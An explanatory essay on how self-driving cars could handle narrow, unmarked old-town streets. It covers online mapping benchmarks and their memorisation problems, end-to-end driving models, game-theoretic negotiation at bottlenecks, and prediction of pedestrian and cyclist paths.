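Online mapping means drawing the street from the car's own sensors. *MapTR* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its network converts pictures from cameras all around the car into a view from above. It then uses this view to output a fixed number of candidate objects, more than a street normally contains, and labels the surplus ones "no object". Every other candidate has a type (lane divider, road edge or pedestrian crossing) and a list of points that trace its shape.

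Training compares these candidates with a true map. The software first pairs each true object with the candidate that fits it best, then pairs up their points. A kerb has no natural beginning, so its points can be listed from either end. MapTR counts both orders as correct, and for a closed shape with *N* points, such as a crossing, it counts all 2*N* orders as correct. Training then penalises the network for wrong types, misplaced points and segments that run in the wrong direction. The fastest version redrew the map 25 times a second on a powerful graphics card.

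The old-town lane has only one of the three types, road edges. They show where the street ends, but a planner still needs a line to follow. Wang and colleagues therefore made that line a prediction target in their OpenLane-V2 dataset, published in 2023. They calculated the centre line of every lane from existing maps, including the unpainted stretches across junctions. A network trained on the dataset has to output these lines even though no camera can see them. Each line has a direction and connects to the lines that a driver can take next. More recent work also labels lane boundaries, and *Learning Lane-Structured Conditioning Fields for Online HD Mapping* (2026) includes "non-visible" as a label alongside "solid" and "dashed".

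This target suits an unmarked street, though the old-town lane would still be an unusual case. Traffic in both directions uses one strip of road, so two centre lines would have to run along it in opposite directions. OpenLane-V2's recordings come from seven American cities and Singapore, where such lanes must be rare.

The connections between lines were also easier to predict than they looked. In the dataset, centre lines run through junctions, so connected lines always touch. *Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?* (2026) tested a simple rule that connects any two lines whose ends meet. At junctions, the rule achieved 92.8 to 96.5 percent of the best possible score, about as good as trained networks. When the researchers removed the lines inside the junctions, its score fell to 0.3 to 0.4 percent. A good score on the original task is therefore weak evidence that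 a network can tell which way cars may turn at an unmarked alley.

### Half a metre counts as correct

Researchers score an online map by comparing each predicted line with the true one. The usual measure is the *Chamfer distance*, which *Enhancing Online Road Network Perception and Reasoning with Standard Definition Maps* (2024) defines as the average distance from the points of one line to the closest points of the other. A prediction counts as correct if this distance is below a threshold. The usual thresholds are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, and *D2HDMap* (2026) still uses them.

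For each threshold and type of object, the *average precision* summarises how many of the true lines the network found and how many of the lines it predicted were correct. The *mAP* is the mean over all thresholds and types, and runs from 0 to 100. OpenLane-V2 is more lenient with centre lines. Its thresholds are 1, 2 and 3 metres, and wider for lanes far from the car, although it uses a stricter distance measure.

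All of these thresholds are larger than the 0.35 metres that the 2.1-metre car has on each side in the 2.8-metre gap. Suppose a network draws both edges of the gap too far to one side by the same amount, and the car follows the middle between them:

| Error to one side | Thresholds at which the edges count as correct | What happens on the tight side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m | 0.15 m to spare |
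| 0.40 m | 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m | The car is 0.05 m too far over and scrapes |
| 0.90 m | 1.0 and 1.5 m | The car is 0.55 m too far over |
| 1.40 m | 1.5 m | The car is 1.05 m too far over |

So a map could get a perfect score and still lead the car into a wall. Scores are also much lower when the threshold is stricter. In *Enhancing Online Road Network Perception*, MapTR scored 40.0 at the 1.5-metre threshold over an extended range, but only 3.3 at 0.5 metres. Adding a simpler map of roads, crossings and pavements raised these scores to 46.6 and 10.8.

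An average can also hide a short, serious error. If a predicted kerb is perfect for 54 metres and 2 metres out for the remaining 6, the average error is about 0.2 metres and the line passes every threshold, even if those 6 metres contain a protruding house corner. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) proposes the *Fréchet distance* instead. This is the largest gap between the two lines when their points are paired in order so as to keep that gap as small as possible. For MapTRv2, the successor to MapTR, the median Fréchet distance was 1.94 metres on the usual test data from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore.

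A car with an online map could still avoid scraping the wall because, like the Mercedes in 2013, it can measure its distance to the wall and the parked cars directly. Lidar's error in doing this is far smaller than any of the thresholds. The map is there to show which way the street goes and which part of it is for driving. The comparison rules out steering through the gap with today's online maps alone, and the benchmark scores don't show whether a car could get through.

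### Networks that remember the street

Even these scores turned out to be too high, because many of the test streets also appeared in the training data. Researchers had split the two main datasets into training and test data by time, but the recording cars kept returning to the same streets. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that more than 80 percent of the test samples in nuScenes were less than 5 metres from a training sample. In Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities, the figure was more than 40 percent.

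They then divided the data by place, so that the training data included none of the test streets. MapTRv2's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on the larger Argoverse 2. When they tested it in districts or cities outside the training area, its score averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

Two other results show that networks scored higher on the old division because they remembered its streets. A network trained on that division drew road edges that were completely hidden in the camera pictures, which it could only do from memory. Adding pictures mainly helped a network recognise the streets they showed. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many pictures of the same nuScenes streets, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the old division but by no more than 0.7 on the separated one.

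Hubbertz and colleagues confirmed the drop with their own measure. When they used the division by Lilja and colleagues, the median Fréchet distance rose from 1.94 to 4.07 metres, more than the width of the whole gap beside the parked cars. They also found that distance from the training streets is only part of the problem, since the network did worse on streets shaped unlike any in its training data. This is a problem in old towns, where hardly any two lanes have the same shape.

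Many researchers have since changed their tests. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the separated division by default. Scores on that division have improved, and *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial photographs to the car's own sensors, achieves 54.7 mAP on separated nuScenes data, about twice MapTRv2's score. Having trained on a street still makes a difference over longer distances. Within an area of 100 by 50 metres, the same network scored 90.1 where its training data covered the street and 39.3 where it did not, though the second figure comes from a small sample. Scores on the old division have also continued to rise. *ReSMap* (2026) reached 84.9 with satellite images, but warns that this division may overestimate how well a network performs in new places.

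European streets are harder still. Schwarzkopf and colleagues trained four online mapping networks on KITScenes, and the best of them reached 9.3 mAP. This score can't be compared with the figures above, because the networks had to find 46 types of object, including traffic lights and many kinds of sign. The score for centre lines alone, which is more informative for an unmarked street, was between 26.5 and 28.2. The recordings include streets with and without paint, so the score in a lane like the one in the example could be lower.

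When snow hides the lane markings on rural roads, *SnowyLane* (2025) finds the lane from roadside infrastructure. The old-town lane has little of this infrastructure, but its walls could serve the same purpose.

### From sensors to path in one network

An end-to-end driving model works without a separate map. Developers usually train it on recorded sensor data paired with the path that a human driver took next, adjusting the model until its own paths come close to the human ones. They don't define a lane for it, but if the drivers in the recordings kept to the middle of the gap beside parked cars, the model can learn to do the same, with or without lane markings.

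Wayve, a London company, is the best-known European developer of such models. The evidence below comes from open research models, which outsiders can retrain and test, so it may not apply to Wayve's.

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) looked in end-to-end driving for the problem that Lilja and colleagues had found in online mapping. In NAVSIM, the standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, 89.6 percent of the test scenes are within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model twice, once using the original split between training and test scenes and once using a split by location, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes. Neither version had been trained on those scenes, but the training data for the original-split version often included other recordings of the same places.

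The score runs from 0 to 100 and drops to zero if the planned path leaves the road or causes a collision.

| Model | Original division | Divided by place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Model without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

The model without sensors cannot recognise a place, so its small drop in score indicates how much of the gap is due to other differences between the training sets. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. The original training therefore improved driving mainly on familiar streets.

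Most of the six-point loss comes from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero almost doubled, from 5.4 to 10.6 percent. The largest single cause was leaving the road by half a metre or more, which in the old-town lane would mean hitting the wall.

The evidence on how far this goes is conflicting. Löwens and colleagues removed all the Pittsburgh recordings from the training data and found no drop for DrivoR in a test with partly computer-generated scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so unfamiliar streets don't explain the whole drop. The question remains open because the two teams used different models and scenes.

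Schwarzkopf and colleagues came closest to testing how well driving models transfer to Europe. They ran models trained on other datasets, mostly from American and Asian cities, on 483 scenes from KITScenes without further training. DiffusionDrive did best. Over three seconds, its path was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, and it complied with the map in 83.9 percent of scenes, compared with 91.5 percent for the human. Models trained on nuScenes did much worse, with errors of more than 2 metres and compliance between 59 and 69 percent.

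A crude comparison weakens this apparent evidence of partial transfer. Assuming that the car would keep its current speed and direction gave an average error of 1.39 metres, which beat every model that did not receive the car's speed and acceleration as direct inputs. Much of the score therefore reflects how well a model continues the car's current movement rather than how well it interprets the street. The test also compares plans with recordings, so no car faced the consequences of its own mistakes. An error of 0.87 metres may mean only that the model drives a little faster than the human did, which is harmless in an empty street, or it may mean that the car would hit a wall.

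### Why the errors are harder to trace

If a car that relies on a map scrapes a wall, its engineers can check the wall's position on the map, the car's estimate of its own position and the planned path, and one of these will usually be wrong. But an end-to-end model turns sensor data into a path through intermediate numbers that have no fixed meaning.

Some models also output a map, which gives engineers limited help in explaining a failure. Poh and colleagues saw Latent TransFuser draw a road outside the view of its cameras and could tell that it had memorized the place. They then trained the models without the map task, thinking that the memory might depend on it. The gap between familiar and new places stayed at about 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive and grew from 3.5 to 5.8 for Latent TransFuser. DrivoR never had a map task and still did worse in new places. So engineers could inspect the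 map, find nothing wrong with it and miss the reason for a failure. To establish the cause, the researchers had to retrain each model on different data and compare thousands of scenes, which would be a slow way to investigate a single minor collision.

### With or without a map

The case for mapping in advance is strongest on a street like the old-town lane. A map shows the road beyond the bend, which the car's sensors can't detect. It can also record that priority to the right applies at the alley, or that a street is legally a traffic-calmed area. Online mapping still does this poorly. On KITScenes, the networks scored between 1.5 and 2.3 for traffic signs. The operator can also use a map to identify lanes that are too narrow before the first trip and leave them out of the operational design domain. If the map is wrong, someone can find and correct the mistake.

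Supporters of mapless driving begin with the cost of maps. Liao and colleagues object that conventional maps are complicated to produce and expensive to maintain, and by early 2024 *MapNeXt* described replacing them with perception as an industry trend. A car that relies on perception can drive where nobody has made a map, and an outdated map can't mislead it about where the kerb is. Even a car with a map needs this ability, because it has to deal with roadworks. In 2013, the Mercedes had an excellent map but still needed a human to get past a delivery van.

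The results on memory weaken the case for driving without a map, but do not refute it. A network that drives best on streets from its training data is in effect using a map that nobody can read, check or update. If the town moves a kerb, an engineer can redraw a lanelet in minutes, whereas a network may need retraining. However, the drop on Argoverse 2 was much smaller than on nuScenes, which suggests that larger and more varied training data reduce the dependence on memory. A company with recordings from hundreds of European towns might do considerably better than the research models.

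Many developers now work somewhere in between. *MapGCLR* (2026) describes networks that combine live sensor data with ordinary navigation maps, outdated high-definition maps or records of earlier drives. Navigation maps are cheap to use because they already cover most European streets. However, *SDTagNet* (2025), which uses the written details in these maps, found that networks given such additional data tended to become more dependent on familiar places. On KITScenes, SDTagNet had the best overall score of the four networks but the lowest for centre lines, so the extra information did not help with the line that matters most on an unmarked street.

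The sensible approach depends on who needs the path. At the mapping rate for KITScenes, an old town of one square kilometre would take about 170 hours to map, and a taxi company could easily spend that time on a place it serves every day. But a manufacturer that sells cars to private owners can't know in advance which streets they will drive on.

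## How do two cars settle who goes first when only one fits?

A car in the old-town lane has just reached the second parked car when a van comes round the bend towards it. Only 2.8 metres of width remain, so they cannot pass each other there. The van can stop short of the parked cars, the car can back out, or one of them can pull into a space that a resident has left free. The rule that the driver beside the parked cars gives way is little help, because the car had nobody to wait for when it set off.

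Other passages look wide enough for two cars but aren't. Suppose rows of parked cars on both sides leave 4.5 metres between them. Two cars, each 2.1 metres wide with mirrors, take up 4.2 metres. That leaves 0.3 metres for three gaps, one between the moving cars and one on the outside of each, or 10 centimetres per gap. In practice one car waits, and the traffic code doesn't determine which one when cars are parked on both sides.

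In *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, a Karlsruhe dissertation from November 2025, Li writes that streets like this are very common in Europe, especially in older districts, but that there is hardly any data on how many there are.

### Why a forecast is not enough

A self-driving car can plan around a forecast of what a van on the far side of a wide road will do, because the van's driver will do much the same whatever the car does. This is less reliable in the passage, where the van driver's decision depends on the car's.

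Suppose the van driver goes ahead 90 percent of the time if the car hangs back, but only 10 percent of the time if the car is already moving into the passage. A forecast averaged over such meetings might be 50 percent, which is wrong in both cases. A careful planner would not send the car in at 50 percent, so the car hangs back, which raises the true probability to 90 percent. When the van comes through, the forecast seems to have justified waiting.

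*Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (Zhang, Guang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can end in the "freezing robot problem". The software classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the car stops where it is or shuffles back and forth.

### The meeting as a game

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. In its simplest form, the meeting has two players, the car and the van, with two options each. The table shows how many seconds each loses, with the car's loss first. The numbers are invented, and 500 seconds stands for a scrape and the exchange of insurance details.

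| | Van waits | Van goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car waits** | 20, 20 | 8, 0 |
| **Car goes** | 0, 8 | 500, 500 |

Of the four outcomes, the two in which one vehicle goes and the other waits are stable. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing only their own decision. But each driver prefers the one in which they go first. If both go, they collide or end up nose to nose, and if both wait, they are deadlocked.

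Suppose neither driver can tell what the other is about to do, and each goes with probability *q*. A driver who waits then loses 20(1 − *q*) + 8*q* seconds on average, and one who goes loses 500*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 20/512, or about 4 percent, and at that value neither driver gains by changing their odds. Both wait in 92 percent of meetings, and both go in about one in 655. If a collision counted as 5,000 lost seconds instead of 500, *q* would fall to 0.4 percent and both would wait more than 99 percent of the time. Engineers should give collisions more weight in the car's planning, but doing so will cause more deadlocks unless they also give the car some way to settle the order.

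*STCLocker* (2025), a method for testing several self-driving cars together, defines deadlock with a diagram that has an arrow from each car to the car it is waiting for. If the arrows form a closed loop, none of the cars in the loop can move. Two cars in a passage form a loop when each waits for the other. The method searches for traffic situations that produce such loops without any car breaking a safety rule. This is useful because a fleet of cars that always give way could pass every collision test and still block a street.

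Real drivers face an easier problem than the players in the table because they can watch each other. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, covers leader-follower models, in which one vehicle acts first and the other responds. Once the car has visibly committed to going, the van driver loses 8 seconds by waiting and 500 by going, and so waits. But this gives both drivers a reason to commit early, and if both do, they meet head-on.

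A traffic rule avoids the problem by fixing one of the two stable outcomes in advance. Shu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, used this idea to build a planner that takes the right of way from the traffic rules, uses it to set the car's behaviour, and then looks for a Nash equilibrium. They tested it in simulation and on a full-size vehicle. No such rule applies between two rows of parked cars, so the car has to work out who goes first from what the other driver does.

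### How the Mercedes waited in 2013

The Mercedes that drove from Mannheim to Pforzheim met oncoming cars on narrow village streets. Its cameras could recognise them up to 200 metres away. Software by Ziegler and colleagues matched each car to the map, worked out which routes it could take in the next few seconds, and assumed that it would follow its lane and stay the same distance from the right-hand edge. The software turned each forecast into areas that were off limits to the Mercedes at particular moments. If an oncoming car was going to fill a passage, no path was left, and the Mercedes waited until the other car had come through.

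This was safe, and the safety operator never had to intervene suddenly anywhere on the route. But the software predicted the same behaviour from the other driver whatever the Mercedes did, so it could not account for how edging forward or pulling in might change the other driver's decision. Ziegler and colleagues counted narrow passages with oncoming traffic among the hardest situations of the drive. Some passengers compared the car to a learner driver, and the team called its overall behaviour "far inferior" to an attentive human's. They wanted better predictions of what other people would do.

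Later planners adjust to the other car's behavior during the encounter. In a simulated test of *MARC* (2023), a car pulled out to pass a parked vehicle while another approached fast in the opposite lane. When the oncoming car seemed unlikely to yield, the first car returned to its own lane, waited, and passed once there was room. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a planner that learned when to press ahead and when to yield in a narrow lane. It finished sooner than a planner that always forecast the same distance ahead, apparently because it hesitated less. The researchers also tried it on a real vehicle.

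### Learning to negotiate by practice

The best-known work on this kind of street is *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021), from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It simulates a straight residential road with six to eight parked cars on each side. Two cars that cannot communicate approach each other along the single strip left between the parked cars. Every 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, each chooses to drive on at up to 29 km/h, pull over to the right, or stop in the strip. Ordinary control software does the steering and braking.

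The cars learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to the reward. Once the two were within 80 metres of each other, the reward at each moment was proportional to

(1 − *c*) · *v*_own + *c* · *v*_other

where *v*_own and *v*_other are the speeds of the two cars and *c* is a number between 0 and 0.5 that Killing and colleagues call cooperativeness. At 0, only the car's own progress counts. At 0.5, it makes no difference which car gets ahead. Getting through earned a large bonus, while a collision or running out of time brought a penalty, and the penalty for a collision rose with speed.

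In training, each car drew its *c* at random and could not see the other car's. A second network, which judged how good the actions were, received the other car's *c*, steering and acceleration, which made learning more stable. The network that drove the car did not receive this information, and it was the only one used after training.

Killing and colleagues' project page shows the same two failures as the payoff table. Two selfish cars play chicken, and two very cooperative cars hesitate because neither has a preference about who goes first.

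For comparison, the researchers wrote two sets of fixed rules. Under the first, a car pulled into the next free gap as soon as the other was within 90 metres, and 89.1 percent of meetings succeeded. The second set calculated how far each car could get before a collision and sent it towards the furthest gap it could reach, which worked in 96.4 percent of meetings. Both failed mostly on nearly symmetrical streets, where the two cars had the same options and made the same choice. The learned drivers succeeded 99.1 percent of the time, even though both cars ran the same software. Killing and colleagues suspect that the learned drivers broke the symmetry by reacting to small details of each other's movement.

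Pairing cars from separate training runs hardly changed the average, which was 99.05 percent, and the results varied less between easy and difficult pairings. The best single result was 99.5 percent, for a car with a *c* of 0.3, so a car that gave somewhat more weight to its own progress than to the other's did better than a selfless one.

A failure rate of 0.9 percent is about one failure in 110 meetings, so a taxi that had ten such meetings a day would fail about once every eleven days. Killing and colleagues count both crashes and timeouts as failures and give no separate collision rate, so it is unclear how serious those failures would be. A car stuck for a minute is a nuisance, but a taxi service could not continue with a head-on collision every eleven days.

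The larger doubt is whether the simulated opponents resemble human drivers. They varied in driving style, but all were trained by the same method and had the same three actions. None could reverse, flash its lights or act out of anger. Killing described the subject in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Could Help Solve Last Mile Delivery Challenges* as "the unwritten rules of the road", and simulated cars trained only with each other may develop unwritten rules that no human driver knows. The algorithm had run only in simulation when GlobalSpec's *New algorithm helps self-driving cars navigate narrow streets* appeared in August 2021.

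### Finding a gap and backing into it

The planner by Zhang and colleagues starts with the street rather than the other car. It calculates the strip of road that a car from each end would cover if it kept as close to its own side, steering around parked cars, as its turning circle allows. Two cars can pass each other only where these strips don't overlap, and these places are the meeting gaps. The planner chooses a gap based on both cars' positions and speeds, then chooses how to enter it. The first choice is to drive in forwards and stop. If the gap is too short for that, the car drives past and reverses in, or cuts in at an angle if there is no time to reverse.

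In simulation, the planner got through without a collision in 88 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the layout, with 25 runs for each. An earlier planner designed for narrow roads did so in 68 to 88 percent. A general-purpose planner succeeded in 80 percent of runs with a single large gap, but only 4 percent when the gap was on the wrong side of the road. The oncoming cars were replays of recorded drives and did not react, so every collision was the planner's fault. This makes the comparison fair, but the simulation did not test how two cars negotiate who goes first.

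Zhang and colleagues then used model cars 26 centimetres long, with cardboard boxes as parked cars and volunteers steering the oncoming car by remote control. In one test, a cautious volunteer stopped and would not move forward. The planner had been cutting into the gap, but it switched to reversing. This made room and showed that the car was giving way, and the volunteer then drove through. The planner completed nine of ten meetings at a very tight gap without a collision. When volunteers steered both cars, only two of ten meetings at that gap succeeded. In four, a volunteer waited at the end of the road, and the other four ended in a crash.

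This does not show that the software is better than human drivers. The volunteers had a few minutes' practice with a toy car and watched it from outside, while the planner received the positions of the boxes and the other car, with some random error added. The road was a metre wide, equivalent to more than 11 metres for a car 2.1 metres wide. Boxes narrowed it, whereas the old-town lane is narrow because of its walls. That lane also bends, and the planner assumes a straight road. One principle still applies to the lane: a planner should identify where two cars can pass before it lets the car enter, and should be able to reverse. None of the drivers trained by Killing and colleagues could get out of a passage once both cars were in it.

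Backing out also takes time. At 5 km/h, a car needs 18 seconds to reverse 25 metres, and it has to watch for people walking behind it. If another car has followed it in, that one has to reverse first.

More recent work has used real vehicles, though not always at bottlenecks. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested an automated Renault Zoé with a human driver in another car on a closed track in Versailles. Both cars turned left at the same moment at a junction without traffic lights. The automated car had to negotiate with a real person, but each car had its own 3.15-metre-wide lane, so neither would have had to back up.

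*DriveFoundry* (2026), which improves a learned driving model and its data together, does cover the bottleneck in its questions and answers about traffic scenes. One question is what would change if an oncoming vehicle moved towards the middle to get round an obstruction on its side. The answer is that both vehicles could need the same central gap at once, and that space that had looked sufficient could disappear. This is the right thing to notice, but describing the problem correctly is weaker evidence than braking in time.

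### Flashing lights, waves and moving aside

Human drivers flash their headlights or wave each other through, but these signals are less reliable than they seem. Li points out that a flash can mean "go ahead" in one situation and "watch out" in another. In the traffic observations Li reviews, drivers at bottlenecks settled the order almost entirely through movement, keeping their speed if they meant to go first and slowing down if they meant to yield.

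This suits a self-driving car fairly well, since its sensors already measure speed and position, but it still has to interpret them. Li warns that a car may not recognise that a driver who slows or pulls over is offering to let it through. A self-driving car usually stops and waits when a situation is unclear, so neither car moves. A driverless car also has nobody to wave back, and a passenger who happens to gesture at the window could send the other driver a signal that the car doesn't detect.

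Li used a driving simulator to test what such a car could do instead. Forty people approached a bottleneck at 24 km/h while another car came the other way. Before each run, they read that the other car was either automated or driven by a person. The same software drove it every time, and the label made no difference to how they behaved. The yielding car helped most by moving a metre away from the centre line as it slowed down. People then went first more often and decided sooner. A strip of cyan light below the windscreen also helped, but less, and some people found that it made them less sure. The participants had learned the light's meaning beforehand, which drivers on a real street would not have done.

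*Communication via motion* (2021) describes a similar experiment in Munich with 34 drivers. They also passed more quickly and crashed less when the automated car moved sideways as well as changing speed.

The car has only 35 centimetres to spare on each side in the old-town lane, so it would have to signal by moving aside before it reached the parked cars. Li's simulated car began its signal 30 metres before the bottleneck, but drivers in the lane may not see each other until they are 20 metres apart.

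*Communication via motion* also found that human drivers could not control the situation when a fault made the automated car change its manoeuvre partway through. Yet the planner by Zhang and colleagues reconsiders its decision more than 20 times a second, and *MARC* pulls out and drops back. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for abandoning a chosen gap, but about 7 percent of their planner's decisions still changed when there were two gaps to choose from, compared with 24 percent for the older narrow-road planner. Some changes must be more dangerous than others. A car that gives up its turn briefly confuses the other driver, but one that offers the turn and then takes it back may hit them. A sensible planner would therefore let the car give up its turn at any time, but not take it back once the other driver has started to move.

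### Would connected cars do it better?

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, thinks all this overstates the problem. In his 2015 blog post *Meeting on a narrow road*, he argues that computers should handle such meetings much better than people do. The map shows every place where two cars can pass. If the cars also share their positions, normally through a server, they can adjust their speeds to arrive at one of these places together.

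Suppose two cars are 200 metres apart and the only passing place is 80 metres from one and 120 metres from the other. If the farther car drives at 24 km/h and the nearer one slows to 16 km/h, both reach it after 18 seconds and neither has to stop. Cars connected through a server could arrange this long before they saw each other, even if a bend blocked the view.

In principle he is right. A connection removes the uncertainty that makes the payoff table difficult, so any fixed tie-breaking rule will work. Researchers have also tried more elaborate negotiation. In *CoLMDriver* (2025), language models in the cars exchange messages until they agree on what each car will do. In *Towards Interactive and Learnable Cooperative Driving Automation* (2024), a language model proposes the order in which the cars go. Adding this step raised the success rate at junctions and merging lanes, where cars can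 avoid a collision only if their decisions are compatible.

This works only if both cars are connected. If a share *s* of the cars on a street is connected and they meet at random, both are connected in *s*² of the meetings, which is one in a hundred when *s* is 10 percent and one in four when it is 50 percent. Templeton suggests that human drivers could use a phone app, but admits that they are unlikely to do so reliably unless they are fined for not using it.

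He also says that a self-driving car that meets a human driver can choose a passing place, arrive early and wait, or reverse to the nearest one, using its map and sensors on all sides. This should work well on a country road with a long view. In the old-town lane, two cars each doing 20 km/h that come into view 20 metres apart would meet in 1.8 seconds. That may be enough time to stop, but not to choose where. The passing places aren't reliably on the map either, because many are parking spaces that are empty only at some times of day.

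Templeton also suggests that the car could show the human driver instructions on a screen. Li cites guidance from the International Organization for Standardization that advises against such commands and recommends that a car show only its own state and intentions. A driver who crashed while following an instruction would have good reason to blame the car.

Templeton's simplest point is that a self-driving car can be useful without driving every road. If it can't manage a street safely, its operator can exclude that street, and the passenger can walk the last few hundred metres or take a taxi with a driver. A British reader objected in the comments that his 18-mile commute included at least ten stretches of single-lane driving, each with its own local custom. Templeton replied that developers could record the customs on the map, and asked what fraction of all roads are like that.

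The share of trips affected matters more than the share of streets, because one impassable stretch is enough to disrupt a trip. If 5 percent of street sections were off limits and a trip used 20 sections picked at random, 64 percent of trips would include at least one of them. The actual figure would be lower, because cars can take detours and because narrow streets lie close together, so many trips never go near them. But for someone who lives among them, nearly every trip starts or ends on one. People who can walk the last few hundred metres and have nothing heavy to carry can get around this by doing so.

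## How can a car share a street with people on foot and on bicycles?

A van that meets the car in the old-town lane can drive on, wait or reverse. People on foot have far more options. They walk beside the car or towards it, stop in the middle of the roadway to talk, and come out of front doors that open straight onto it. They also cross the lane anywhere, whereas on a main road most people cross at junctions and zebra crossings, which developers know the software has to monitor.

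Where it passes the parked cars, the self-driving car is also only 35 centimetres from the house fronts. Someone leaving a house at a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second is in its path a quarter of a second after stepping out, and its sensors cannot detect them through a closed door.

People also travel in groups, and when one goes, the others tend to follow. Many look at the driver's face before they step out, to check that the driver has seen them, which they can't do if the car has no driver.

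### Speed comes first

The stopping distance is again *d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed, *t* is reaction time and *a* is deceleration. Half a second is a plausible reaction time for a self-driving car, compared with about one second for an alert human driver. The table is again for dry ground and braking at 7 metres per second squared. The last column covers the case where a child steps out from between the parked cars, 4 metres ahead.

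| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | What happens to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 9.1 m | The car hits the child at 30 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 2.8 m | 2.2 m | 5.0 m | The car hits the child at about 13 km/h |
| 10 km/h | 1.4 m | 0.6 m | 1.9 m | The car stops 2 metres short |

At 30 km/h, the car reaches the child before the brakes act. It can stop within 4 metres only if it is driving at about 17 km/h or less. A human driver who reacts in one second would have to stay below 12 km/h, so the self-driving car's quicker reaction lets it drive about 5 km/h faster. On wet cobbles, where a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared may be more realistic, the self-driving car's limit drops to about 14 km/h.

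Driving slowly adds little time on a short street. A car takes 24 seconds to drive 200 metres at 30 km/h and 72 seconds at 10 km/h. Even at 10 km/h, it can't stop in time if a child runs out one metre ahead, but it has only a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 km/h.

Driving slowly solves much of the safety problem, but it doesn't give the car room to overtake. Suppose a woman with shopping bags is walking ahead of the car, beside the parked cars. In towns, the German traffic code requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake someone on foot or on a bicycle. The car, the woman and the space between them would need about 4.1 metres, but the gap is 2.8 metres wide. The car has to stay behind her at walking pace until the street widens or she leaves the roadway. It would also have to stay behind a cyclist, who would usually be faster.

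### Predicting people in an old Dutch town

The car also has to plan for people who are not yet in its way. Trajectory prediction uses a person's recent movement, usually with a map, to estimate where that person may go over the next few seconds. It normally produces several possible paths, because someone walking towards an alley may turn into it or carry on.

Researchers have mostly trained path-prediction software on data from streets where cars dominate. In the American dataset Argoverse 2, vehicles make up 92 percent of the road users whose paths the software has to predict, pedestrians 6 percent and cyclists 2 percent, according to *Learning to Predict Mixed-Traffic Trajectories in Urban Scenarios from Little Training Data* (Prutsch and Possegger, 2025).

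The View-of-Delft recordings come from a setting much closer to the old-town lane. A car with cameras, lidar and radar made them in Delft, a Dutch town with narrow streets, bridges and many bicycles. The original dataset was for detecting road users. Boekema, Martens and colleagues (2024) adapted it to test prediction in *Multi-Class Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic Using the View-of-Delft Prediction Dataset*. They added a detailed map and selected 1,850 examples, made up of 934 pedestrians, 347 cyclists and 569 vehicles. In each example, the software receives half a second of movement and has to predict the next three seconds. In three seconds a pedestrian can walk about 4.2 metres, almost the full width of the old-town lane.

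Boekema and colleagues tested two neural networks, PGP and P2T. PGP looks for likely routes along the lanes on the map, while P2T uses a picture of the map. They compared both with a simple calculation that assumes everyone keeps their current speed and direction. PGP did best overall, followed by the simple calculation and then P2T. The simple calculation was good enough for vehicles, which mostly drive straight on, but clearly worse than PGP for pedestrians and cyclists.

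Some of the failures would matter on any narrow street. When a pedestrian crossed the road between a vehicle and another pedestrian, PGP predicted that the one crossing would walk into the vehicle. When a cyclist turned left at the last moment, only P2T had included the turn among its predictions, but it did not account for another road user nearby.

PGP did far worse in Delft when Boekema and colleagues trained it only on nuScenes, the dataset from Boston and Singapore, than when they trained it on Delft data. They reported a 2,234 percent increase in its error, but this figure is hard to believe. Prutsch and Possegger list an average error of 0.46 metres for PGP in Delft, so such an increase would mean an error of more than 10 metres over three seconds, much further than a pedestrian walks in that time. An earlier analysis from Delft gave an increase of 108 percent, or about double the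 error, which is more plausible. Training on nuScenes was still useful as a first step, since following it with training on Delft data reduced the average error by 32 percent compared with training on Delft data alone.

PGP's routes follow lanes in their legal direction. This is a weakness in an old town, because people on foot don't walk in lanes and cyclists often ride against the legal direction. In *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*, Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) gave each kind of road user its own version of the map. Vehicles kept the legal lanes, and cyclists could use them in both directions. For each pedestrian, the map had eight directions around the person, lined up with the street, and a point for standing still. The team also used the lidar recordings to find more training examples behind and beside the car. Together, the changes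 reduced the average error by 22 percent for pedestrians, 20 percent for cyclists and 18 percent for slower vehicles.

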